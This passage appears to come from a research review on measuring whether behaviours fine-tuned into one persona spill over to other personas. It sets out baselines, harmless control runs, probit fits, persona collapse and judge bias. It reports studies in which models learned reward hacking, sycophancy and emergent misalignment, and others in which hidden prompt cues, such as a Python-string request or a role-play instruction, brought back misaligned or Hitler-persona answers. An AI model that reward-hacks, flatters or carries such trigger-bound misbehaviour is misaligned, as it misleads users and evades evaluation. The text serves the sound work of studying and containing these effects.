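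Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, also subtracted a baseline for each prompt. They tied a bad trait to a made-up token that users cannot type, then tried to bring the trait back with 21 prompts that users can type. Some of these prompts described malicious personas, which might draw dangerous advice from a model never trained to give it, so the baseline was the original model's danger score under the same prompt. On sports and finance, even the most effective prompt raised the score by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

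Researchers can average the changes along the rows or columns of a full training–evaluation grid. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) does this for models fine-tuned on one task in one language and tested on others. It measures transfer as the percentage-point change from the model before fine-tuning and leaves out the cell for the task and language used in training. A language's donor score is the average change in other languages after training in that language. Its recipient score is the average change in that language after training in others.

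The same scores can be calculated for the invented goblin grid in the first section. Training the assistant raised the counselor by 44 points and the merchant and journalist by 47 each, so the assistant's donor score is the average, 46. The counselor's donor score is 2.7, because training the counselor raised the other three by 6, 1 and 1. The merchant's recipient score is 24, the average of its 47-point rise from training the assistant and its 1-point rise from training the counselor. With a larger grid, recipient scores could be used to identify personas that pick up almost any habit, whichever persona learned it first.

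### Small changes and extreme rates

The spillover ratio is unstable when the trained persona has barely changed. If the trained persona rose by 2 points and the bystander by 1, the ratio is 0.5. One more point for the trained persona would make it 0.33, and one less would make it 1. Chance differences between samples of questions can be this large, so the ratio needs a confidence interval. When the training has hardly worked, it is better to report the two changes without the ratio.

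Rates near 0% or 100% cause another problem, because a persona close to the limit has little room to move. In the experiment on harmful requests, acceptance without a system prompt rose by the full 100 points. The malicious AI rose from 76.1% to 100%, so its ratio of 0.24 was the highest possible, however strongly the training affected it. The harmless assistant had a similar ratio, 0.26, but this doesn't show that the training affected the two bystanders about equally.

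Africa and Holmes report a case where the rate had even less room to rise. They fine-tuned Gemma-4-31B on programs that cheat by hard-coding the expected answers to tests. The original model already did this 96.9% of the time when a prompt asked for it, and after ordinary fine-tuning the rate was 97.5%. The rate could have risen by at most 3.1 points, so the rise of 0.6 points is not evidence that the training had little effect. In their plots for other tasks, Africa and Holmes grey out the panels where the original model already follows the prompt, or where no model shows the trait, because these panels give no information about the training. A bystander with a baseline near 100% should be marked the same way.

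The ratio also depends on whether increases are measured in percentage points or as relative growth. OpenAI used relative growth for goblin mentions. If mentions double from 1% to 2% under a bystander persona and from 40% to 80% under the trained persona, the ratio is 0.025 in percentage points but 1 in relative growth.

Economists face a similar choice with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. According to *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020), this can be true of the level of an outcome but not of its logarithm, or the reverse, and there is often no theoretical reason to prefer one. For the choice not to matter, a similar condition must hold for the whole distribution of outcomes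 without the policy, not just the average.

Persona researchers can test the original model instead of assuming a trend, but they still have to choose a scale, such as percentage points or relative growth, before they can call two changes equal. Wichers and colleagues warn that *k* also depends on this choice. Percentage points are more useful to a company that wants to know how many of its users will see a goblin. Relative growth is better for detecting a habit that has begun to spread but is still rare.

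### Spillover after two rounds of training

In the two-stage experiment from the previous section, Zhao and colleagues trained a behaviour under the default persona and then again under another prompt. The baseline for the second stage is the model from the end of the first, and correcting for it changes the results considerably.

| Behaviour | Second-stage prompt, before → after | Other prompts, before → after | Final rates divided | Changes divided |
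|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | 40.2% → 72.8% | 46.4% → 68.0% | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Sycophancy | 60.5% → 77.5% | 52.3% → 70.8% | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Reward hacking | 74.2% → 76.8% | 64.5% → 71.0% | 0.92 | 2.5 |

*Rates before and after the second stage, from Zhao and colleagues, averaged over three second-stage prompts. The last two columns are calculations from these rates.*

Much of each behaviour was already present before the second stage began, so the final rates and narrowness alone don't show how much that stage spread it. By both measures, all three behaviours appear to have spread almost completely and to nearly the same degree. Narrowness was 4.8 points for goblins, 6.7 for sycophancy and 5.8 for reward hacking.

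The changes differ much more than the final rates do. The second stage raised goblin mentions by 32.6 points under its own prompt and by 21.6 points elsewhere, about two-thirds as much. Sycophancy rose slightly more elsewhere than under the trained prompt. For reward hacking, the ratio of 2.5 is not good evidence that the other personas learned far more than the trained one, because it comes from dividing 6.5 points by only 2.6. If the final matched rate had been one point higher, the ratio would be 1.8, and if it had been one point lower, 4.1. One can conclude only that the second stage added little reward hacking anywhere.

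In the second stage, goblin mentions rose by about a third less under the other prompts than under the trained one. Zhao and colleagues write that this stage improved the behaviour equally across prompts, which is a fair description of sycophancy but not of goblin mentions.

The first stage made the goblins spread much further in the second. The ratio was 0.66 with the first stage and below 0.01 without it, even assuming the untrained model never mentions goblins. The gain under the trained prompt was smaller after the first stage, partly because that persona already mentioned goblins in 40.2% of answers and so had less room to increase. But the smaller gain explains only part of the higher ratio, because the other personas' gain grew.

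These ratios are approximate for two reasons. First, the published figures are averages over three second-stage prompts, and dividing two averages can give a different result from averaging the separate ratios. Suppose training under one prompt raised both the trained persona and the others by 10 points, a ratio of 1, and training under another raised the trained persona by 50 points and the others by 5, a ratio of 0.1. The average of the two ratios is 0.55, but dividing the average changes gives 7.5/30, or 0.25. Second, the "other" prompts probably include the default, which the first stage trained directly. If so, the 46.4% for goblins before the second stage is not purely a bystander rate.

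### Comparing models that learned equally well

Even with a correct baseline, the ratio can depend on how strongly the model learned the behaviour. Suppose two training methods both start from rates of zero. The first reaches a matched rate of 80% and a bystander rate of 30%, a ratio of 0.38. The second reaches 50% and 12%, a ratio of 0.24. The second method's ratio may be lower because it confines the behaviour better, or only because it trained the model less. The first method might also have produced a bystander rate of 12% if the researchers had stopped it at a matched rate of 50%. To find out, they need to know how the bystander rate rises with the matched rate.

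Mukherjee and colleagues measured curves of this kind for behaviours that spread from one topic to another. They fine-tuned five models with learning rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so that some runs barely changed the model and others taught it the behaviour thoroughly. They plotted each run's rate of the behaviour on the trained topic against its rate on another topic.

The points lay close to a straight line after the conversion to standard deviations described earlier, called the probit transform (Φ⁻¹). The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where small changes in percentage points can matter most. A rise from 1% to 2% is 0.27 on the probit scale, slightly more than the 0.25 for a rise from 50% to 60%.

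Rates of exactly 0% and 100% would become infinite, so the researchers adjusted the counts slightly. If *k* of *n* answers show the behaviour, the converted rate is

*z* = Φ⁻¹( (*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1) )

With this correction, the value for 0% depends on the number of questions. A model that gives no unsafe answers to 256 medical questions gets −2.89, while one that gives none to 85 questions about social problems gets −2.52. Anyone who uses the formula for personas should therefore ask every persona the same number of questions, because otherwise two bystanders that never mention goblins could appear to differ.

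Like the spillover ratio, the slope of the fitted line measures how much the rate on the other topic changes per unit of change on the trained topic. But the slope uses the probit scale, and it comes from many runs at different strengths instead of a single before-and-after comparison.

In the two-method example, the first method's rates of 80% and 30% become 0.84 and −0.52 on the probit scale, and the second method's rates of 50% and 12% become 0 and −1.17. A line with a slope of 0.77 passes through both points, so the two results could come from one method at two strengths, even though their ratios differ. Researchers would need more runs of each method to check this, because any two points lie on some line. The choice of scale makes less difference when all the rates are far from 0% and 100%. For the goblins in the two-stage experiment, the ratio of the changes is 0.65 on the probit scale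 and 0.66 in percentage points.

### How well the line predicts

The lines fit the pooled runs of all five models closely, with an R² of at least 0.9 for each of the 14 pairs of topics in the main analysis. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model from the other four, the median R² fell to 0.67 for unsafe advice but was 0.94 for sycophancy. The typical prediction error was about 10 percentage points for both.

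In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, R² was negative, meaning the line's predictions were worse than using the held-out model's own average rate for every run. OLMo-3-7B, for example, had an R² of −6.81 when trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking. Its typical error was 14.3 points, not drastically worse than elsewhere. R² was so low mainly because the model's unsafe rate on cooking hardly varied between runs, which made its average a very good prediction. The same model was also unusual when trained on sports and tested on medicine, with a slope of 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

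The lines are still useful for checking whether a training method limits spread or only weakens learning. For all ten pairs of topics, training only the last three layers of a model gave a lower slope for unsafe advice than training only the first three. However, two lines can differ in height, so a lower slope does not guarantee a lower rate on the other topic.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the rates directly by pairing runs that trained the first layers with runs that trained the last layers. Paired runs had to use the same model and nearly the same settings, apart from the learning rate, and their unsafe rates on the trained topic could differ by at most two points. This gave 302 pairs and 1,450 comparisons on other topics. The run that trained the last layers had the lower unsafe rate in 63.2% of the comparisons, but the median difference was only about 2 points.

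The difference was much larger among runs that had learned the behaviour well. When both runs gave unsafe advice in at least half of their answers on the trained topic, the run with the last layers trained had the lower rate on other topics in 94.4% of comparisons, by a median of 28 points. This is probably because weakly trained models had little unsafe behaviour to spread, whichever layers the researchers trained. These 1,450 comparisons are not independent, since one pair of runs can supply up to five of them, and three-quarters of the pairs came from one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

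The slope also depended less on the scoring rule than the rates did. Mukherjee and colleagues had language models judge whether each of 547,156 answers was unsafe. When they applied a second, stricter definition to the same answers, the share counted as unsafe fell from 25.4% to 4.3%. Any spillover in percentage points would have shrunk with it. But when they fitted lines from medicine to home repairs using three combinations of judge and definition, the slopes stayed between about 0.56 and 0.70.

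All of these results come from held-out topics rather than held-out characters, so the probit line is untested for bystander personas, and there is some reason to doubt that it would work for them. A system prompt can separate behaviours more sharply than a change of topic does, as it did for goblins trained under prompts other than the default. If a habit never spreads to the bystanders, the line is flat and its slope adds no information beyond the rates. One could test this by training goblins under one persona at several strengths and fitting a separate line for each bystander.

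Researchers can compare models with similar matched rates without relying on a line. For example, in Zhao and colleagues' study, Qwen3-4B learned the goblin habit slightly better with the penalty that preserves the default persona than without it, so weaker learning cannot explain why the habit spread so much less with the penalty.

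## When a bystander changes, what besides spillover could explain it?

Suppose researchers train a merchant persona to flatter its customers, and a grading model then finds flattery in 30% of the answers from a counselor persona they didn't train. The habit may have spread from the merchant, but there are other possible explanations. The counselor may have flattered people before the training, or fine-tuning of any kind might have made it start. The model may have learned to flatter regardless of the prompt, or it may no longer be able to play a counselor. The grading model may also have misclassified a warm tone as flattery. Testing each explanation requires a separate comparison, and most of these require one more training run or one more set of test answers.

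### A habit the persona already had

Testing the model before fine-tuning, with the counselor prompt and the same questions, shows how much of the 30% was already there. Skipping this test is most misleading when the persona's description invites the behaviour. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the malicious AI persona already accepted 76.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and someone who tested only the fine-tuned model would have attributed its full 100% acceptance rate to the training.

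Villains are risky bystanders because a model playing one may give harmful advice before any fine-tuning. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a short system prompt to make GPT-4.1 play Lord Voldemort and asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. Without any fine-tuning, the model advised turning the populace against them. A model playing the scientist Curie took on the role just as fully but kept its usual values. A study that trained a merchant to give harmful advice and used Voldemort as a bystander would find plenty of harmful advice from Voldemort even if nothing had spread from the merchant.

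The questions also have to stay the same before and after training. On one item in *Personascope*, a fine-tuned model gave the target answer in 80% of runs when asked a leading question and in none when asked an open one. Asking an open question before training and a leading one afterwards could therefore produce a large change from the wording alone.

### An effect of fine-tuning in general

Subtracting the baseline removes old habits but not the general effects of fine-tuning. For those, researchers need a harmless control run like the one in *Story Imprinting*. Here they would train a second copy of the model under the same merchant prompt, on the same questions, with answers that contain no flattery. The effect of the flattery itself is then

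rate after flattery training − rate after harmless training

with both rates measured under the counselor prompt. The two sets of answers should differ in as little else as possible. In the goblin experiment, for instance, all the training answers had the Playful Mentor's nerdy voice, so the best control would be answers in the same voice without the goblins.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code and, separately, on secure code as a control. Afterwards both versions answered most ordinary questions with code. A grader's coherence score, out of 100, fell from 96.0 to 7.4 after the insecure code, but it also fell to 28.1 after the secure code, so the first drop is not by itself good evidence that the insecure content caused the harm. Costa and Vicente left the model out of their main analysis.

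Researchers can also vary the amount of harmful material. *Conditional misalignment* mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions, then tested the models under a system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. With 90%, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%. The average rate rose steadily with the share of insecure code, which fine-tuning in general would not explain. But on some individual questions the rate fell as the share grew, so a test with only one or two questions could have shown the opposite trend.

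A knowledge test is easier to run but is a weaker check. It can show that training has badly damaged a model, but any fine-tuning can make a model more flattering without reducing its knowledge.

### A lesson the model did not tie to the persona

The merchant prompt may have played no part in what the model learned. Researchers can check this by training on the same flattering answers with no system prompt. If the counselor's rate is again about 30%, there is no reason to think the merchant persona mattered.

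The two-stage experiment by Zhao and colleagues contains this comparison, although they ran it for another purpose. For goblins, the average rate elsewhere was 46.4% after training with no system prompt and 0.4% after training under the other prompts, so the training prompt made almost all the difference. For sycophancy, the rates were 52.3% and 46.1%, so the training prompt mattered much less. That 46.1% is hard to attribute to a habit spreading from one character to another, because the rate was even higher after training with no character in the prompt.

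A weakness of this control is that a model without a system prompt still has a default persona. If the Persona Hierarchy Model is right, training that default is the surest way to affect the other personas. The run is therefore better understood as a benchmark for wide spread than as training without a persona. An alternative is to divide the same examples among many personas, none of them bystanders, so that no single persona is linked to the flattery.

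A bystander can also change because of a word in its prompt. *Conditional misalignment* also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

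A sailor would make a poor bystander for that model. The sailor persona might well give harmful answers, but the ordinary assistant also gives them when someone mentions fishing, so the cause could be the words associated with sailors rather than spillover. Researchers can test this by leaving out the persona and putting the words suspected of triggering them in the question.

### A model that no longer plays distinct characters

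Bystander tests rely on the counselor prompt still producing a counselor after training. Costa and Vicente argue that harmful fine-tuning can cause "persona-model collapse", in which the model gets worse at representing characters, telling them apart and keeping each one consistent. In the usual account of emergent misalignment, by contrast, the Assistant becomes a darker character but the model can still play the others as before. The collapse and the change in the Assistant could also happen together.

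The study tested three versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B: the original model, one trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. Each version answered a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 personas, such as a senior tour guide specialising in Himalayan flora. The questionnaire has 30 scored items, rated from 0 to 5, such as whether respect for authority is something all children need to learn. Each persona answered every item ten times, giving about 30,000 ratings per version. The personas were bystanders because the code examples trained the ordinary assistant.

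After fine-tuning on insecure code, the personas gave extreme ratings much more often. The change was especially large in GPT-4o, and most of it appeared again on a 44-item personality questionnaire.

| GPT-4o | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score on open questions (0–100) | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Lowest or highest rating, moral questionnaire | 19% | 48% | 73% |
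| Lowest or highest rating, personality questionnaire | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| Cases where repeated ratings differed by four points or more | 0 | 2 | 109 |

*Results from Costa and Vicente. The last row counts combinations of persona and question, out of 3,000, on the moral questionnaire.*

The secure code also had a large effect, at least on the moral questionnaire. Without that control, the whole rise from 19% to 73% would have looked like a result of the insecure code.

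Costa and Vicente compared whole distributions of ratings using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Zhao and colleagues also used in their penalty. The average distance from the original ratings across the four model families was 2.03 bits after fine-tuning on insecure code and 0.57 bits after fine-tuning on secure code. Within each family, the insecure version moved 3.0 to 5.2 times as far as the secure one.

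Two further measures use the individual personas. Susceptibility, *S*, is how much the personas' average ratings differ from each other:

*S* = average over questions of the standard deviation of the personas' mean ratings

If one persona averages 2 on a question and another averages 4, *S* for that question is 1. If they move to 0 and 5, it is 2.5. Susceptibility rose in all four families after fine-tuning on insecure code, by 70% on average. By this measure the personas became more different from one another, which fits poorly with a theory of collapse. Costa and Vicente interpret the rise as a loss of nuance, in which personas that used to disagree slightly now take opposite extremes.

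Robustness, *R*, measures how consistently a persona answers the same question. If σ̄ is the average standard deviation of a persona's repeated ratings, then

*R* = 1 / σ̄

*R* fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after secure code. A 75% fall means that repeated ratings vary four times as much as before, and a 60% fall means two and a half times as much. Fine-tuning in general therefore accounts for four-fifths of the loss in *R* but only about half of the increase in σ̄, so its share of the damage depends on which measure is used.

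The disagreements between repeated ratings were also larger after insecure code. After secure code, they usually spanned one point, but after insecure code, between 49% and 74% of them spanned two points or more, depending on the model. A persona can answer 3 and then 4 while holding much the same opinion, but one that answers 1 and then 5 doesn't seem to have a settled opinion.

Training on bad medical, financial and sports advice produced weaker versions of the same pattern in Qwen3.5 and a smaller model, Qwen3.6. Susceptibility rose by 4% to 16%, though several increases were small compared with their margins of error. Robustness fell by 38% to 47%, compared with 26% after training on good medical advice.

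### How strong is the evidence for collapse?

Costa and Vicente checked whether the models had become less capable. On a general knowledge test without personas, none of the four models did clearly worse after fine-tuning on insecure code. They also gave GPT-4o tables that matched letters to numbers and asked it to look up the number for a letter. All three versions of the model answered correctly 300 times out of 300, so a general failure to follow the questionnaire's format can't explain GPT-4o's extreme ratings.

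The ratings also differ from those of a villain. When the original models played toxic characters, such as a corrupt gang enforcer, they rated care and fairness low. Most of the insecure models, answering as themselves, still rated care and fairness high and raised their ratings for authority, loyalty or purity. This suggests that the Assistant hadn't simply turned into one of those characters, though Costa and Vicente tried only eight.

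They also looked for collapse in the activations of Qwen3-235B. They gave it 1,000 persona prompts, recorded the activations at the last token of each, and estimated how many directions the variation between personas occupies. Their measure is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction *i*. Four directions with equal variation give a ratio of 4. If one direction has a variation of 7 and the other three have 1 each, the ratio is 100/52, or about 1.9, because most of the difference between personas now lies along one line.

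At the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure model than in the original, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the secure model's. Averaged over all 94 layers, the insecure and secure models differed by only half a percentage point. Each model was also trained only once, so the difference might not appear in a second pair of runs.

Qwen3 was not an ideal model for this, because its coherence on open questions fell from 98.8 to 51.2 after fine-tuning on insecure code and to 45.6 after fine-tuning on secure code. Costa and Vicente excluded DeepSeek-V3.1 because harmless training had damaged it almost as much as harmful training, and by that standard Qwen3 is doubtful too. The behavioural results in GPT-4o are more convincing, since its coherence stayed above 95 throughout.

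### Why collapse changes the conclusion

A collapsed persona can appear to have acquired a trait when its answers have only become more erratic. Suppose the counselor rates the item about children and authority 3 every time before training, and after training rates it 5 half of the time and 1 the other half. A researcher who counts ratings of 4 or more as authoritarian will report a rise from 0% to 50%, even though the average is still 3 and the share of 1s has risen just as much.

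If the counselor is still a compassionate listener but now also flatters people, the developer can try to confine that one unwanted habit, for example with contrasting examples. But removing the flattery won't bring the counselor back if the prompt no longer produces a recognisable one. Flattery in twelve distinct personas is good evidence that it has spread widely, but if all twelve prompts produce roughly the same character, testing them is closer to measuring one bystander twelve times.

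Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking each persona questions unrelated to the target behaviour, several times each, before and after training. They then calculate how much of the variation in the answers lies between personas and how much between repetitions by the same persona. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this calculation for the style of self-introductions, but did not compare results before and after training. In one role-play model, MiniMax-M2-Her, only 17% of the variation came from differences between personas, so two introductions by the same character differed almost as much as introductions by two different characters.

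That model might look collapsed to someone who tested it only after training. Xiao and colleagues found too little variety among personas in all eight models they studied, so only a comparison with the original model can show that a given round of training reduced that variety.

The comparison should also use more than one kind of question. Xiao and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on characters from literature. On a personality questionnaire with a five-point scale, 83.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers were the middle rating. They measured how much of the scale the personas used with

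*E* = 1 / Σ *p*²

where *p* is the share of personas choosing each option. It is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 5 if all five options are equally common. It fell from 3.36 to 1.36 after the literary training. Yet on moral dilemmas the same fine-tuned model scored 4.27, the highest of all eight. The moral questionnaire of Costa and Vicente might have missed its collapse entirely.

Asking the model who it is isn't enough to test whether a bystander persona has changed, because a counselor may still call itself a counselor after changing in every other respect. Berczi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the Voldemort persona in four ways, two of them by fine-tuning, and every version introduced itself as Voldemort. When asked about silencing journalists, the version that had learned the role from examples in the prompt refused to help, while the others gave advice.

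### Corrupted or miscast

Even when the personas remain distinct, a bystander's rate can rise in two ways. Under persona corruption, the character itself gets worse. Under role miscasting, the character stays the same but the prompt brings out a different one. Suppose the trained merchant flatters people in 60% of answers. If the counselor prompt now brings out the merchant half of the time, and the true counselor never flatters, the measured rate is

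0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 0% = 30%

The counselor prompt could produce flattery in 30% of answers in two ways. The prompt may fail to bring out the counselor in some answers, with all the flattery coming from those. Or it may bring out the counselor every time, and the counselor has learned to flatter in 30% of answers. A reader can tell these apart by marking which answers are in character and counting the flattery in those alone. The rate would be 0% in the first case and 30% in the second.

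A small exploratory study from August 2026 looked for both corruption and miscasting in models with emergent misalignment. It compared the average activations for dozens of roles before and after fine-tuning. Most of the movement was a single shift that all the roles shared. This might be a sign of corruption, but a control model that stayed aligned had shifted too. In the more misaligned models, the assistant had also moved further than the other roles, which might be a sign of miscasting.

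As in Costa and Vicente's study, training the assistant affected the other characters, and harmless training produced part of the effect. The two studies disagree about collapse. In the August study, the variation between roles occupied more directions after fine-tuning in every model, including the controls, whereas in Costa and Vicente's Qwen3 it occupied fewer. One possible reason is that the August study averaged activations over the roles' answers, while Costa and Vicente used the last token of the prompt. The models and training data also differed. Costa and Vicente's measure, the participation ratio, would also miss a shift shared by all personas, because it depends only on the differences between them. It is still unclear whether collapse usually accompanies emergent misalignment.

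### A grader that reacts to something else

Many behaviours have to be judged, and researchers usually use another language model as the judge. That model may respond to features unrelated to the behaviour. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. In a check with 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

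If fine-tuning makes the counselor write in lists, a judge like the ones in the study may score its answers differently. But the study measured which of two answers a judge preferred, so it doesn't show how much formatting would affect whether a judge calls an answer flattering.

Labels can affect judges as well. Mariorivad (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash that an answer came from an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source. Both favoured answers labelled "expert" and ranked those from an unknown source last. Their explanations almost never mentioned the label and cited the content's quality instead. A judge that sees the word "merchant" in the system prompt could similarly expect a sales pitch, and reading its explanations would probably not reveal this.

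The simplest precaution is to hide the system prompt from the judge. Researchers can also test for the problem by showing the judge the same answer twice, labelled once as the counselor's and once as the merchant's, and checking whether the verdict changes. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses this method with labels for an author's gender, race and education.

Hiding the prompt doesn't hide the persona's voice, so people should score a sample by hand. They should see answers from before and after training in random order, without being told which is which. Hand-scoring matters even more for judging whether an answer is in character. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that people correctly identified who was speaking in a dialogue 90.8% of the time, and that the language models it tested did worse.

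For goblins, a search for the word avoids the need for a judge, although it would also count "I won't mention goblins."

An average score can also change because the judge fails to score some answers. In Costa and Vicente's study, Qwen3.5 has an average alignment score of 53.5 after fine-tuning on insecure code, but the judge scored only 140 of 240 answers. If the missing 100 had all scored 0, the average would be 31.2, and if they had all scored 100, it would be 72.9. Both are well below the original model's 88.8, so the conclusion that alignment fell holds either way, though it might not if the drop were smaller.

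### Reading the control runs together

The cases in the table below differ only in their controls. In each, the merchant has learned to flatter, and the grader finds flattery in 30% of the counselor's answers.

| Counselor before training | After harmless training as merchant | After flattery training, no system prompt | After flattery training as merchant | The same answers, scored by hand | Personas still distinct? | Conclusion |
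|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 28% | 45% | 30% | 29% | Yes | Little sign of spillover. The counselor already flattered some users, and harmless training added most of the rest. |
| 5% | 6% | 31% | 30% | 29% | Yes | The counselor learned to flatter, but the merchant prompt made no visible difference. |
| 5% | 6% | 52% | 30% | 30% | No | The counselor's character has broken down, so its rate is not evidence that a single trait spread. |
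| 5% | 6% | 52% | 30% | 7% | Yes | The grader is probably reacting to tone or format. |
| 5% | 6% | 52% | 30% | 29% | Yes | Spillover from the merchant is the best explanation, at about 24 points. |

*Invented figures, for illustration only. All rates are for the counselor. The grader supplied all of them except those scored by hand.*

The 24 points in the last row are the difference between 30% and the 6% baseline, which comes from the harmless run instead of the untrained model. The 52% in the same row suggests that the merchant prompt limited the spread of flattery, since the counselor flattered much more when the model learned the habit without that prompt.

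The second row may not reassure a developer, because the training data still caused the flattery, and users who talk to the counselor get it whichever way the model learned it. The row rules out the narrower claim that the habit came from the merchant in particular, so choosing a similar persona for the training would not prevent the spread.

Real results will often combine several rows. A counselor might gain ten points from fine-tuning in general and another ten from the flattery, while also becoming less consistent. Researchers can also give the model from the harmless run the same test for distinct personas. If its characters blur just as much, the flattery didn't cause the blurring, and gentler training may avoid it.

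## When no bystander changes, what has been shown?

Suppose researchers train the merchant to flatter customers. The counselor flatters people in 5% of answers both before and after training, and eleven other bystanders don't change either. The training seems not to have spread flattery to other personas, but that conclusion holds only if the merchant learned to flatter, the test could have detected flattery in the bystanders, and the bystanders resemble the personas people will use.

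The merchant's own rate shows whether it learned the behavior. If that rate rose only from 5% to 10%, and the bystanders picked up a fifth of the change, each bystander's rate would rise by one percentage point, which a test with 100 questions would probably miss. In the extreme case, there is almost no learned behavior to contain. This happened when Zhao and colleagues used a penalty in reinforcement learning that almost stopped reward hacking under the trained prompt too.

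Resemblance depends on the intended use. Twelve unchanged occupations tell a developer little about the vampires and pirates on a role-play site.

### Positive controls

Checking whether the test could have detected flattery is harder. The questions may have been about dates and distances, which give no occasion to flatter. The grader may have missed gently worded flattery, or the persona may have refused to answer. Even if a few dozen answers contain no flattery, the persona may still flatter at a low rate.

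Laboratories check that a test can detect its target by running a positive control, a sample that should give a positive result. If a virus test comes back negative for a sample known to contain the virus, a patient's negative result on that test is no evidence that the patient is uninfected. In a bystander test, the positive control can be a persona, a prompt or a second model for which a working test should detect the behaviour.

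The simplest check is to ask the merchant the same questions as the bystanders and score the answers with the same grader. If the merchant flatters in 60% of these answers, the questions and the grader are good enough to detect flattery. But this doesn't show that the model could flatter under the counselor prompt.

To check that the test can detect spread, researchers can try the same bystanders on a model in which the habit is known to spread. Training the flattery with no system prompt is a good way to make such a model, because a change to the default persona tends to reach the others. The goblin experiments included this control, and training with no system prompt spread the goblins widely. This showed that the test could detect goblins outside the trained prompt, so their near-absence after training under other prompts is good evidence that the habit did not spread.

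A persona close to the merchant, such as a shopkeeper, can serve as a positive control within the same model. It is less dependable than the virus sample, because the habit may not spread to the shopkeeper. If the shopkeeper flatters and the counselor doesn't, the habit's spread ends somewhere between them. If neither flatters, the habit may be very narrow or the test may be insensitive.

Prompting a model to flatter is a poor positive control because it shows that the grader can recognise flattery, but not that the test can detect spillover.

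### Clean answers to standard questions

Research on emergent misalignment provides the best evidence that a null result can mislead. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied three ways of making training on harmful data safer: mixing in harmless data, following it with harmless training, and adding text that makes the harmful behaviour acceptable. All three could produce models that gave few or no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but many of these models still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the training data.

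The GPT-4o models that misbehaved when asked for a Python string, for example, gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. The cue brought back the same broad misbehaviour that undiluted training produces, with misaligned answers that were not about code.

The size of the effect varied greatly. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt, compared with zero for the original model. GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a similar educational framing, while the rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same framing, so the framing alone did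 not cause the misalignment.

The third approach can leave triggers that are hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models hardly ever called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training prompt. They also did so at a substantial rate when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

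Results also varied between repeated training runs. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. A single run could produce a null result by luck, so one such result is weak evidence about the training method.

### Bystanders that share nothing with the training

A bystander set can miss the same things as the standard questions. Suppose the merchant learned to flatter in emails about purchases, and the researchers ask the counselor and the journalist about physics and cooking. The test then differs from the training in both persona and topic. If the bystanders don't flatter, the habit may be specific to the merchant, or it may appear in any persona when someone mentions a purchase.

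Researchers can separate these by asking every persona both kinds of question.

| Persona | Flattery on general questions | Flattery on questions about a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant (trained) | 45% | 60% |
| Counselor | 5% | 35% |
| Journalist | 5% | 33% |

*Invented figures, for illustration only. Before training, every rate was 5%.*

The general questions alone would suggest that the merchant prompt had contained the habit. The questions about purchases show that it had not.

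Some personas are more informative when their behavior doesn't change. After training on poisonous fish recipes, a rise in the sailor's rate of harmful answers is hard to interpret. But the sailor is one of the most useful personas for a null result, because the claim of containment is much stronger if even the sailor gives no harmful answers.

A habit can also attach to a task. In one informal experiment, researchers taught a model to do one task in bold type and another in plain text, then asked for the opposite styles. The model sometimes kept the style it had learned with each task, and in some runs the new instruction had no effect. Testing bystanders only on unfamiliar tasks would miss such a habit.

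Developers who don't know which of their training examples are harmful can't easily write the right cues. The model's activations may help. In Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on bad advice under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The 7B model then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time under the training prompt. To predict which other prompts would bring the behaviour back, they calculated

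similarity(*t*) = average over questions *q* of cos( *h*(*q*, *t*), μ )

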